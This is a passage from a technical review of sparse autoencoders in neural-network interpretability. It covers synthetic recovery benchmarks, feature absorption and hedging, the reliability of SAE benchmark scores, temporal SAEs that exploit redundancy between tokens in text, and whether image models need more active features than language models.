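With equal frequencies, the three failing SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance. This is possible because 3,200 directions crowd a 100-dimensional space. Even if the directions are random and none is a true feature, the closest one to any given point usually captures more than a tenth of its squared length, and 20 well-chosen ones can capture most of it.

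TopK's success shows that these data contain enough information to find the dictionary, so the other SAEs must have failed because of how they were built or trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves less room for alternative solutions because it strictly limits the number of active features for every input. Redundancy can't explain why one SAE recovered almost the whole dictionary and another almost none of it, since both were trained on the same data.

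With long-tailed frequencies, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but nearly all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. In these data, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of activity, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the dictionary with little loss in reconstruction quality. The recovery principle also favours common features.

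The long tail cut TopK's recovery by more than half but raised the other three SAEs' recovery from almost nothing, presumably because very frequent features are easier to find.

### A generator closer to real networks

Features in real networks are rarely independent, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a generator with correlated features and hierarchies. The generator has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 34 features are active on average. Of the 16,384, 10,880 belong to hierarchies like that of "dog" and "Labrador", with at most one child of each parent active at a time. Feature frequencies again have a long tail. The SAEs are deliberately smaller than the true dictionary, with 4,096 features.

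Two scores measure recovery. The direction score is the average cosine similarity between learned features and true ones, matched one-to-one. The F1 score measures whether a learned feature fires on the right inputs. It combines precision, the share of the learned feature's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the true feature's occurrences on which the learned feature fires.

Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear readout can detect these features well. It would not work well in the more crowded space, where 20 features of strength 1 are active in 100 dimensions. There, overlap between directions adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to each readout, and around 40 inactive features would score higher than a typical active one. With 34 active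 in 768 dimensions, the noise falls to 0.21, and an inactive feature almost never scores higher than a typical active one.

Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed properties of the data one at a time.

| Property | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition (more features than dimensions) | from 1,536 dimensions down to 256 | lower explained variance, except with matching pursuit |
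| Strength of correlations | from 0 to 0.25 on the generator's scale | higher explained variance except with Matryoshka, slightly lower F1, mixed direction scores |
| Variety of correlation patterns | from 1 to 100 underlying patterns | negligible |
| Firing frequency | all features scaled together | similar ranking of the SAEs |
| Spread of each feature's strength | standard deviation from 0.5 to 10 | better direction scores, lower F1 |
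| Depth of the hierarchy | from 3 levels below the top to 6 | similar ranking of the SAEs |

Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time, as the earlier code for speech did. As superposition increased, its explained variance rose while its F1 and direction scores fell, because it was using chance overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

The correlation result is the most relevant to redundancy, because correlated features make the parts of a single activation easier to predict from one another. Stronger correlations improved most reconstructions but made the features slightly worse. A modality with more of this redundancy could therefore have higher explained variance but a less clean decomposition. The effect was small, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that superposition and hierarchy overshadowed it.

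They never removed the hierarchy completely or changed the shape of the frequency distribution, so their experiments do not show how much damage each causes. It is also unclear which SAE works best. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on this benchmark with L0 set to 20, Matryoshka had the lowest average similarity to the true directions (0.31, against 0.64 for TopK). The two studies used different training settings and similarity scores.

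### Absorption, hedging and the wrong L0

Hierarchy can cause absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, as in the earlier example of a "dog" feature that stays off for Labradors. Suppose "dog" is active alone on 30% of inputs and together with "Labrador" on another 10%. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. The true dictionary has an average L1 penalty of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. If the learned Labrador feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, "dog" can stay off whenever the Labrador feature is active. The Labrador feature then has strength √2, about 1.41, so the average penalty falls to 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.44 while the reconstruction stays perfect.

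Shi and colleagues describe an SAE feature in the language model Gemma 2 2B that fired on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead. Deleting the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, so it was carrying the information the S feature had missed. Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35% and increased with dictionary size and sparsity. These rates come from a single task, first-letter spelling.

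Hedging occurs when a dictionary has too few features and blends correlated ones to reduce its error. With the same data but only one learned feature, a feature pointing exactly along "dog" misses "Labrador" on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.1. Turning it about 17 degrees towards "Labrador" lowers the error to 0.07, but the feature then matches neither concept exactly. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds this kind of minimum for an SAE with one learned feature, somewhere between the parent's direction and the sum of parent and child. In its experiments, SAEs with as many learned features as true ones learned the true features despite the correlations. When features tend not to occur together, the encoder for one mixes in a negative amount of the other, and a stronger L1 penalty does not correct this.

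Even a large enough dictionary can learn merged features if L0 is too low. Suppose "salt" and "pepper" each occur alone on 10% of inputs and together on another 20%, again with strength 1 and perpendicular directions. If the SAE can use only one feature per input, the true dictionary has an average squared error of 0.2, because it misses one of the two whenever they occur together. Replacing the pepper direction with a merged "salt and pepper" direction lowers the error to 0.05. If the SAE can use two features, the true dictionary has no error and the merged one does worse, because it would need a negative strength to represent pepper alone exactly.

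Setting L0 too high causes a different problem. If salt and pepper never occur together but the SAE can use two features, any pair of directions spread slightly wider in the same plane also reconstructs every input perfectly, so the objective no longer identifies the true pair. Shi and colleagues report evidence for both kinds of error, from a study that concluded that many commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If one modality has more active features per token than another, the same k could be about right for one and too low for the other.

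### Do the usual scores reveal these failures?

Korznikov and colleagues tested the substitute scores that researchers use for real networks by preventing SAEs from learning properly and checking whether the scores fell. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions. One kept its decoder directions random, another kept its encoder random, and a "soft-frozen" version had to keep each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

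The table gives the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as the language of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
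| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a lot about the true features, so its high scores are weaker evidence against the tests than they appear.

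The fully frozen decoder is a better control, and it did much worse on explained variance and causal editing. But its random directions still contained some information about the data, because the researchers drew them to match the correlations in the activations. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance was only 0.43, so matching the correlations improved reconstruction considerably before the decoder had learned any features.

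Across three sets of activations from two language models, full training gave significantly higher explained variance than restricted versions in all 30 comparisons, but significantly better probing results in only 21 and causal editing results in only 20. Training clearly helps, but a good score on these tests doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features. When the researchers looked at examples from SAEs on the image model CLIP, some trained features in two of the four layers were clearer than random ones, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

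Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs on language models. In one check, Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each learned feature had another feature's direction. Probing accuracy only went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Both scores depend only on when features fire, which helps explain why an SAE with random directions can do well on these tests.

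Chanin then compared the scores of 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench with their known quality. Probing broadly tracked the direction score but reached its ceiling too early. With 16 features per probe, accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every SAE, even though direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading clue. It ranked 11 of the 35 SAEs above an artificial SAE that used the true directions and exact strengths.

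With 500 features deleted, that test and a related one, targeted probe perturbation, gave lower scores on real activations as training progressed. Chanin recommends avoiding both. The most reliable test was a version of probing with 113 datasets, but even this separated similar SAEs poorly. Across four closely related Matryoshka designs, only 7 of 34 scores differed between designs by clearly more than chance would explain.

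The scores' reliability may also depend on the data. Chanin made features fire half as often or one and a half times as often, and trained five new SAEs in each case. The correlation between probing accuracy and direction score was zero when features fired less often and perfect when they fired more often. Five SAEs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing modalities. Features may fire more often in one modality than in another, and the same score could then mean different things.

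### Which data properties have causal support?

The causal evidence is strongest for frequency, because Korznikov and colleagues changed its distribution while keeping the number of features, the dimensions and the average number of active features the same. Superposition clearly affects reconstruction, and correlation has a small effect on whether features fire on the right inputs. The evidence for hierarchy comes mainly from small examples in which we can calculate the best solution. The type of SAE, its size and its L0 also matter, and in the equal-frequency experiment the type of SAE mattered more than any property of the data did elsewhere.

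None of this tests redundancy between tokens. Korznikov and colleagues' generator and SynthSAEBench both draw each data point independently, so successive points share no information. Real activations do share information across tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the signal along a feature's direction in a language model persists after the token that activated it. Adding earlier feature activations also improved the reconstruction of later tokens, but not for SAEs trained on shuffled activations.

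Such dependence could cause harm by making L0 wrong. *Priors in Time* argues that SAE objectives assume a roughly constant number of active concepts over time. If concepts accumulate as a text goes on, an L0 that suits the beginning may be too low later.

The equal-frequency generator draws each point independently, and a small change to it would allow a direct test. Each active feature would stay on for the next token with probability 0.9, and inactive features would switch on just often enough to keep each frequency at 0.625%. The sets of active features at successive tokens would share about 142 bits of information instead of none, while each token on its own would have the same distribution as before. The best dictionary for a standard SAE would not change, so with enough varied data recovery should stay about the same. A large drop in recovery would be the first direct evidence that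 redundancy between tokens itself damages it.

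## How well do sparse autoencoders work on text?

Researchers have trained their largest SAEs on language models, so text is the usual standard for judging other modalities. Text SAEs find many features people can name, but they miss rare concepts and seldom beat simpler tools on practical tasks.

### What the largest dictionaries contain

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Greek and other languages. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

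Another feature represents errors in computer code. It fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C or Scheme and on a division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in an English sentence. Forcing the feature on made Claude produce an error message for code that had no error. Forcing it to a large negative value made Claude give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. These interventions are stronger evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature, because they show that the feature influences what the network does.

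Individual neurons would not have worked as well as the features. For 82% of the features checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A language model's explanations also predicted the activity of randomly chosen features significantly better than that of randomly chosen neurons.

Most of this evidence concerns only whether a concept is present when its feature fires, because Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present.

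### What the dictionaries miss

The three SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained and lacked features for many things Claude can recall. For example, Claude can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature SAE.

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so the threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. In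 the synthetic experiments, SAEs also recovered mainly the most frequent features.

Several features together may represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If the network represents the city this way, the pair is the better decomposition, just as separate colour and shape features describe a blue square better than a single feature for both. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts into more specific features instead. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the next and eleven in the largest, and the training objective does not determine which number is right.

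Repeated runs also don't agree on the features. Paulo and Belrose measured the 30% seed stability in Llama 3 8B, and they saw the same problem in several layers of three language models and on two datasets. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

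### Results on practical tasks

If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should help with tasks that depend on concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, the test suite whose reliability Chanin later examined. It covers probing, causal editing and the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model, as well as reconstruction, interpretability and absorption. They found that SAEs with better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably do better on the other tests. High scores should also be checked against a control, because the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues built came close to trained ones on some of the same tests.

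Other researchers compared SAEs with methods that don't use a dictionary, usually linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAEs to have an advantage when labels are scarce, unbalanced or wrong, or when the test data differ from the training data, because a classifier that chooses among ready-made concepts should be less likely to learn the wrong pattern. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods did not consistently improve the results. SAEs also seemed good at finding spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but simple baselines turned out to do about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they repeatedly saw an early advantage for SAEs disappear once they had looked hard for a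 strong baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those seen in training. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team lead Neel Nanda later described a broader shift towards judging methods by measurable tasks on current models.

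These results weaken the case for SAEs as tools, but they give less evidence about whether the features are correct. A linear probe is trained on labels for one concept and can use the whole activation, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, while an SAE has to describe every concept at once without labels. SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to label, which these tasks mostly do not measure.

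### How redundant text activations are

Shannon's guessing experiment showed that text has a lot of redundancy between words, but an SAE is trained only on a network's activations. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues measured how much the activations of neighbouring tokens depend on one another, and compared this with the assumptions behind SAE training.

Their argument treats the training loss as a statement about probabilities. The squared error corresponds to the probability of the activations given the codes, and the sparsity penalty to the probability of the codes before seeing any data, known as the prior. Since the total penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

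P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λS(z₁)) × … × exp(−λS(z_T))

Because the factors are identical and multiplied together, the codes are independent and follow the same distribution. The expected number of active features is therefore the same at the 500th token of a text as at the first.

However, an ordinary SAE will usually give similar codes to neighbouring activations that are nearly identical, whatever the prior assumes. The argument therefore shows that SAE training makes no use of redundancy between tokens, but not that the resulting codes are independent.

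To test whether the number of concepts stays constant, Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each position, they averaged the squared cosine similarity between pairs of activations from many texts, then divided one by that average. If activations are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the average is 1/100 and the estimate is 100. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text. They conclude that later tokens take more concepts to describe.

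The measurement alone does not establish this. If every token had exactly one active feature, chosen from 10 perpendicular features at the start of a text and from 100 later on, the intrinsic dimension would rise from 10 to 100 while L0 stayed at 1. The result does show that activations at later positions vary more from text to text.

### Testing the 80% figure

Lubana and colleagues also measured how closely a weighted sum of earlier activations can match the current one. With 500 tokens of context, these sums captured up to 80% of the variance.

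Part of this is automatic, because any large set of vectors spans much of a space. Two vectors pointing in different directions in a plane can be combined to match any third vector in it. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, 500 random directions capture on average 500/2,304, or 22%, of any activation. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, they capture 12%. The measured figure is far above both. The curves the researchers fitted to their data show that the gap is proportionally larger with less context.

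| Tokens of context | Variance captured, fitted curves | Random directions, Gemma | Random directions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 to 25% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 55 to 59% | 4% | 2% |
| 500 | 71 to 76% | 22% | 12% |

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, though. Activations from all texts tend to vary along some of the same directions, so 500 tokens from an unrelated text would probably also capture more than 22%. Comparing a token's own context with context from an unrelated text would be a fairer test of redundancy.

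Capturing variance this way is also easier than predicting it, because the calculation uses the target activation itself to choose the best weights. Lubana and colleagues provide a better guide with a network trained to reconstruct each activation of Gemma 2 2B from earlier ones. It explained 40% of the variance on web text, 33% on code and 29% on stories, even though its weights on earlier activations could depend on the current one. Text activations are clearly redundant, but the 80% figure overstates how predictable they are.

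### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues built a Temporal SAE that uses this redundancy. It encodes each activation in three steps:

1. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and combines information from them into a predictable part.
2. The SAE subtracts this part from the activation.
3. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder describes the remainder, the new part, with a few features.

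Both parts use the same dictionary and add up to the reconstruction. Only the new part has to be sparse, so the independence assumption now applies only to what the context does not supply. The researchers trained the Temporal SAE and three ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. The error in the table is normalised, and each cell gives figures for stories, web text and code, in that order.

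| Method | Error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.20 / 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.69 / 0.65 |
| TopK | 0.155 / 0.144 / 0.154 | 0.71 / 0.78 / 0.75 |
| BatchTopK | 0.152 / 0.139 / 0.149 | 0.72 / 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Prediction only | 0.34 / 0.36 / 0.38 | 0.29 / 0.40 / 0.33 |
| Temporal SAE | 0.139 / 0.139 / 0.152 | 0.73 / 0.79 / 0.75 |

The Temporal SAE reconstructs activations about as well as BatchTopK does, even though it has an advantage: its predictable part can use any number of features. Using redundancy therefore brought almost no gain in reconstruction.

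The predictable part accounts for 74 to 80% of the reconstruction's length. Lubana and colleagues connect this with the earlier 80% figure, although the two figures measure different things. On its own, the predictable part explains only 11 to 17% of the variance, while the new part explains 64 to 66%. The predictable part may contain a large component that is nearly the same for every token, which would add length without adding variance.

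The main change is in what the codes represent. The researchers split the activations into slowly and quickly changing components and measured how similar each was to the codes, with a maximum score of 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, while the new part scored 0.19 with the slow component and 0.75 with the fast one. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow component and 0.54 with the fast one, so their codes reflect what changes from token to token more strongly but still capture some of the slow component.

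To get text with known event boundaries, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 short stories in which events change abruptly. In one, two girls are counting stars in a field when one of them opens a laptop and starts to write code. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event, while ordinary SAE codes generally had low similarity between tokens. Some of the similarity within events is built in, because the predictable part combines information from many earlier tokens. A running average of ordinary SAE codes would also make nearby tokens similar, so it would be a useful comparison.

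Lubana and colleagues also compared 50 garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation, with unambiguous versions. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb, and the unambiguous version is "The sailors man the boat". With the predictable codes, the similarity between the verb and the subject was almost the same in both kinds of sentence (0.44 and 0.47). With BatchTopK it was 0.05 in one kind and 0.44 in the other. Grouping words by their predictable codes also gave the correct reading, while grouping them by ordinary SAE codes gave the misleading one. But a language model reads from left to right, so its activation at "man" cannot yet reflect "the boat". The stable similarity might mean that the code represents both readings, or only that it changes little from word to word.

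An intervention in an earlier version of *Priors in Time* gives more direct evidence. The researchers gave Gemma a long list of words produced by a random walk on a network of nine words. The links between the words were arbitrary, so the model could learn them only from the list. A plot of the predictable codes reproduced the network's shape. When the researchers used these codes to replace one word's representation with another's, the model's next-word predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words. None of the other codes allowed such edits.

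The benefit also depends on depth. The method worked about halfway through each model, but 81% of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next token, and that ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better. If so, the best assumption about redundancy differs between layers of the same network, even on the same text.

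### Rewarding features that persist

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2026) presents a different method with a similar name, the T-SAE. It sets aside 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and trains them to stay similar between adjacent tokens, rather than predicting an activation from its context. The assumption is that a text's topic changes more slowly than its grammar.

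The rest of the loss is like that of a Matryoshka SAE, with the high-level features as the first group. The new term compares texts. Let zᵢ be the high-level code of a token from text i, let zᵢ′ be the code of the token before it, and let s be cosine similarity. For a batch of N texts, the term is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′))]

plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. A code scores well if it resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles the predecessors from other texts. With two texts, a code that never changes has a similarity of 1 with everything, and the expression equals log 2, or 0.69. If each code matches its own predecessor exactly and has nothing in common with the other text's, it falls to 0.31. The comparison therefore stops the SAE from earning the reward with features that are always on.

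Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 features and an average L0 of 20 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They measured roughness as the largest jump in each active feature between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation.

| SAE | Explained variance | Live features | Roughness, high-level features | Roughness, all features | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | 0.75 | 78% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
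| Matryoshka | 0.75 | 76% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 66% | no such group | 0.13 | 0.83 |

Across the whole dictionary, the T-SAE's features are no smoother than BatchTopK's. The added loss term mainly separates features into a group whose activations change slowly across tokens and a group whose activations change quickly.

To find out what the slow group contains, Bhalla and colleagues used probes to predict the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech from the active features. The T-SAE did significantly better than the other SAEs on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. Training rewards almost exactly the ability to identify the question, so that gain is unsurprising. The gain on subject is more informative because the loss treats two questions on European history as different texts.

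In tests on the smaller model Pythia-160M, changing the reward changed what the SAE learned. When the researchers replaced the comparison between texts with a plain reward for similarity between neighbours, accuracy fell by 0.07 for subject and 0.10 for identifying the question. When they instead compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying the question but fell by 0.10 for part of speech. More persistent features are therefore not always cleaner. A feature for plural nouns, for example, should switch on and off quickly, and too much pressure to persist can damage it.

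The slow features had practical uses too. In an experiment with 30 features, the researchers changed the subject of the model's output by forcing T-SAE features on, and the output lost less coherence than with the alternatives. The T-SAE also helped them notice that, in a dataset of human preferences about harmless answers, the rejected answers were longer than the chosen ones, averaging 49 tokens against 38. Counting words would also have shown this, if someone had thought to check length.

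### Same redundancy, different features

Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs on the same layer of the same model, as Lubana and colleagues did in their main experiments. The activations were therefore equally redundant for every SAE in a comparison, and the features differed because of the training methods. Ordinary SAE training makes no use of the fact that a topic persists for 100 tokens, and the resulting features tend to capture details that change quickly. The two temporal methods use that persistence to find features that change more slowly, much as slow feature analysis did with film. Researchers have since extended the T-SAE to video.

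There is stronger evidence that redundancy helps methods that use it than that it harms methods that ignore it. Ordinary SAEs reconstructed the activations as well as the methods that use redundancy and scored the same for interpretability, and neither study could measure recovery. Ordinary SAEs seem to lose mostly information that changes slowly across the text.

Text activations have plenty of redundancy between tokens, and ordinary SAEs still find thousands of features in them that people can name. This makes it harder to attribute disappointing results on images to that redundancy. It could explain a gap between the modalities only if image activations had much more of it, or a more harmful kind.

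## Why do image models seem to need more active features?

The claim that images need far more active features than text comes from a comparison between CLIP and GPT-2. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a version of CLIP that cuts each picture into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels and adds a CLS summary token. Each patch activated 300 to 700 features, while GPT-2 tokens activated 20 to 50 on average. The researchers suggest that vision and language differ fundamentally in sparsity.

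The paper gives the ratio as 3 to 14, but its ranges imply 6 to 35 (300/50 to 700/20). A ratio of 3 to 14 would require GPT-2 tokens to activate 50 to 100 features, rather than 20 to 50. The latest version has the same figures.

L0 also varied within CLIP. In every layer, patches near the centre of the picture, where photographers usually place the main subject, activated more features than patches near the edge. The CLS token had few active features in early layers, much like text, and many more from about layer 6 or 7. The early resemblance to text probably means little, because CLS starts as the same vector for every picture and only gradually collects information from the patches, so at first there is almost nothing for features to describe. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) also found little SAE activity on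 this token in the early layers of DINOv2.

### How the penalty changes L0

The SAEs in this comparison used an L1 penalty, so L0 depends on λ as well as on the data. Suppose an activation is the sum of many perpendicular features with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Under this penalty, every feature stronger than λ/2 is active. With λ = 0.1, 19 features are active and capture 94% of the activation's squared length. With λ = 0.01, 199 features are active and capture 99.4%. Lowering λ on the same data therefore adds 180 active features but improves the reconstruction by only about five percentage points.

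The GPT-2 figures came from publicly released SAEs that all used the same λ, but their average L0 ranged from 12 in the first layer to 71 in a late one, partly because activations grow with depth. Doubling an activation quadruples its squared error but only doubles its L1 penalty, which has the same effect as halving λ. Joseph and colleagues tried values of λ from 10⁻¹² to 1, so the L0 they report for CLIP depends on which SAE they chose.

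The amount of training differed too. The GPT-2 SAEs had about 25,000 features and trained on 300 million tokens, or 12,000 per feature. The CLIP SAEs had about 49,000 features and trained on one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, which is about 64 million tokens, or 1,300 per feature. With so few examples, an SAE may not have learned specific features yet and may combine several general ones instead.

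### Image SAEs at similar reconstruction quality

A fair comparison would require training the same type of SAE on an image model and a text model, with the same number of features and training tokens. Varying λ or k would then show the L0 that each modality needs to reach, say, 90% explained variance. The comparison would also need several networks and patch sizes, because a gap between CLIP and GPT-2 could come from either network's training.

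Prisma, the same team's software library, includes more than 80 SAEs for CLIP and DINO models, but it provides only the image half of such a comparison. File names in Prisma-Multimodal, the team's online collection, appear to include L0 and explained variance, so we can compare a few of these SAEs with others. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports BatchTopK SAEs with k = 30 for several image models, including DeiT3, which was trained to classify labelled pictures. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller dictionary on DINOv2.

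| Network | SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | L1, 25,000 features | 33 | 96% | Public GPT-2 SAEs |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | L1, 25,000 features | 54 | 91% | Public GPT-2 SAEs |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches, layer 10 | L1, 49,000 features | 90 | 72% | Prisma-Multimodal |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches, layer 11, faces only | TopK, 49,000 features | 128 | 89 to 90% | Prisma-Multimodal |
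| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | BatchTopK, 25,000 features | 30 | 90% | *Beyond Semantics* |
| DINOv2 | BatchTopK, 25,000 features | 29 | 96% | *Beyond Semantics* |
| DeiT3 | BatchTopK, 25,000 features | 32 | 79% | *Beyond Semantics* |
| DINOv2 | TopK, 2,000 features | about 200 | 90% | Fel and colleagues |

The L1 SAEs support the original claim, since 90 active features explain less of CLIP's variance than 54 explain of GPT-2's. But with smaller patches and a BatchTopK SAE, 30 active features explain about as much of CLIP's variance as 54 explain of GPT-2's. For DINOv2, L0 differs almost sevenfold between two SAEs, and the one with fewer active features reconstructs better, probably in part because its dictionary is 12 times as large. Reporting sparsity as a percentage can hide such differences. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* reports more than 90% explained variance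 at 80% sparsity, which in a dictionary of 4,000 features would mean 800 active at once.

Explained variance can also be misleading here, because a few DINOv2 patches have very large activations that probably account for much of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs them almost perfectly. CLIP with 16-pixel patches does slightly better than DINOv2 when measured by the average cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions (0.923 versus 0.911). GPT-2 also produces a few very large activations, usually at the first token, so its figures may have the same problem.

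The matched comparison by Nelson and colleagues avoids some of these difficulties, because all its activations have the same length. With 40 active features in each, their TopK SAE for DINOv2 would have to cut its error by about a quarter to match the one for text. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, got a similar reduction on CLIP by raising the number of active features from 20 to 50, which lowered the unexplained variance from 33.2% to 25.1%. If DINOv2 needed the same proportional increase, it would take about 100 active features instead of 40. This is a rough estimate from different networks, but a twofold or threefold gap is more plausible than a 35-fold one.

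### What image SAEs find

A high L0 would matter less if the features were still clean. Pach and colleagues measure one side of this with a monosemanticity score, which tests whether a feature fires on similar pictures. Let aₙ be the feature's strength on picture n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity between pictures n and m according to DINOv2. The score averages the similarity over all pairs of different pictures, giving more weight to pairs on which the feature is strong:

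MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Suppose a feature has strength 1 on two photographs of parrots, which have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and strength 0.1 on a photograph of a ruler, which has a similarity of 0.1 to each parrot photograph. The feature's score is 0.77. If its strength on the ruler were 1, its score would fall to 0.37.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing people two sets of pictures and asking which was more focused on a single thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions from a pool of 71 participants. The majority answer agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 100% when they differed most.

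The best single neuron in each CLIP layer tested scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons. The scoring formula explains part of this gap. Most neurons are somewhat active on almost every picture, so their score is close to the average similarity between random pictures. A feature that fires only on two near-identical photographs would score close to 1, even if it captured little else. The score also doesn't measure whether a feature stays off when it should fire, and it fails as a way to compare different models, as the video results will show.

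These SAEs were trained mostly on CLS tokens, which avoided the problem of redundant patches. Pach and colleagues also trained an SAE on two random patches per image and used it to change the output of LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. Strengthening a pencil feature turned a love poem into one about pencils. In a test of 100 features, suppressing a feature removed its concept and left unrelated ones intact in 52.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a standard method that doesn't use a dictionary.

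Joseph and colleagues also obtained useful features from CLIP. Writing in a picture can mislead the network, which may classify a picture with "tiger" written on it as a tiger. Switching off 495 features related to writing, about 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on one set of such pictures from 54% to 79% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.7 percentage points. In the deeper layers, they could steer only 10 to 15% of features towards particular concepts. The share was about the same for neurons, but the dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons.

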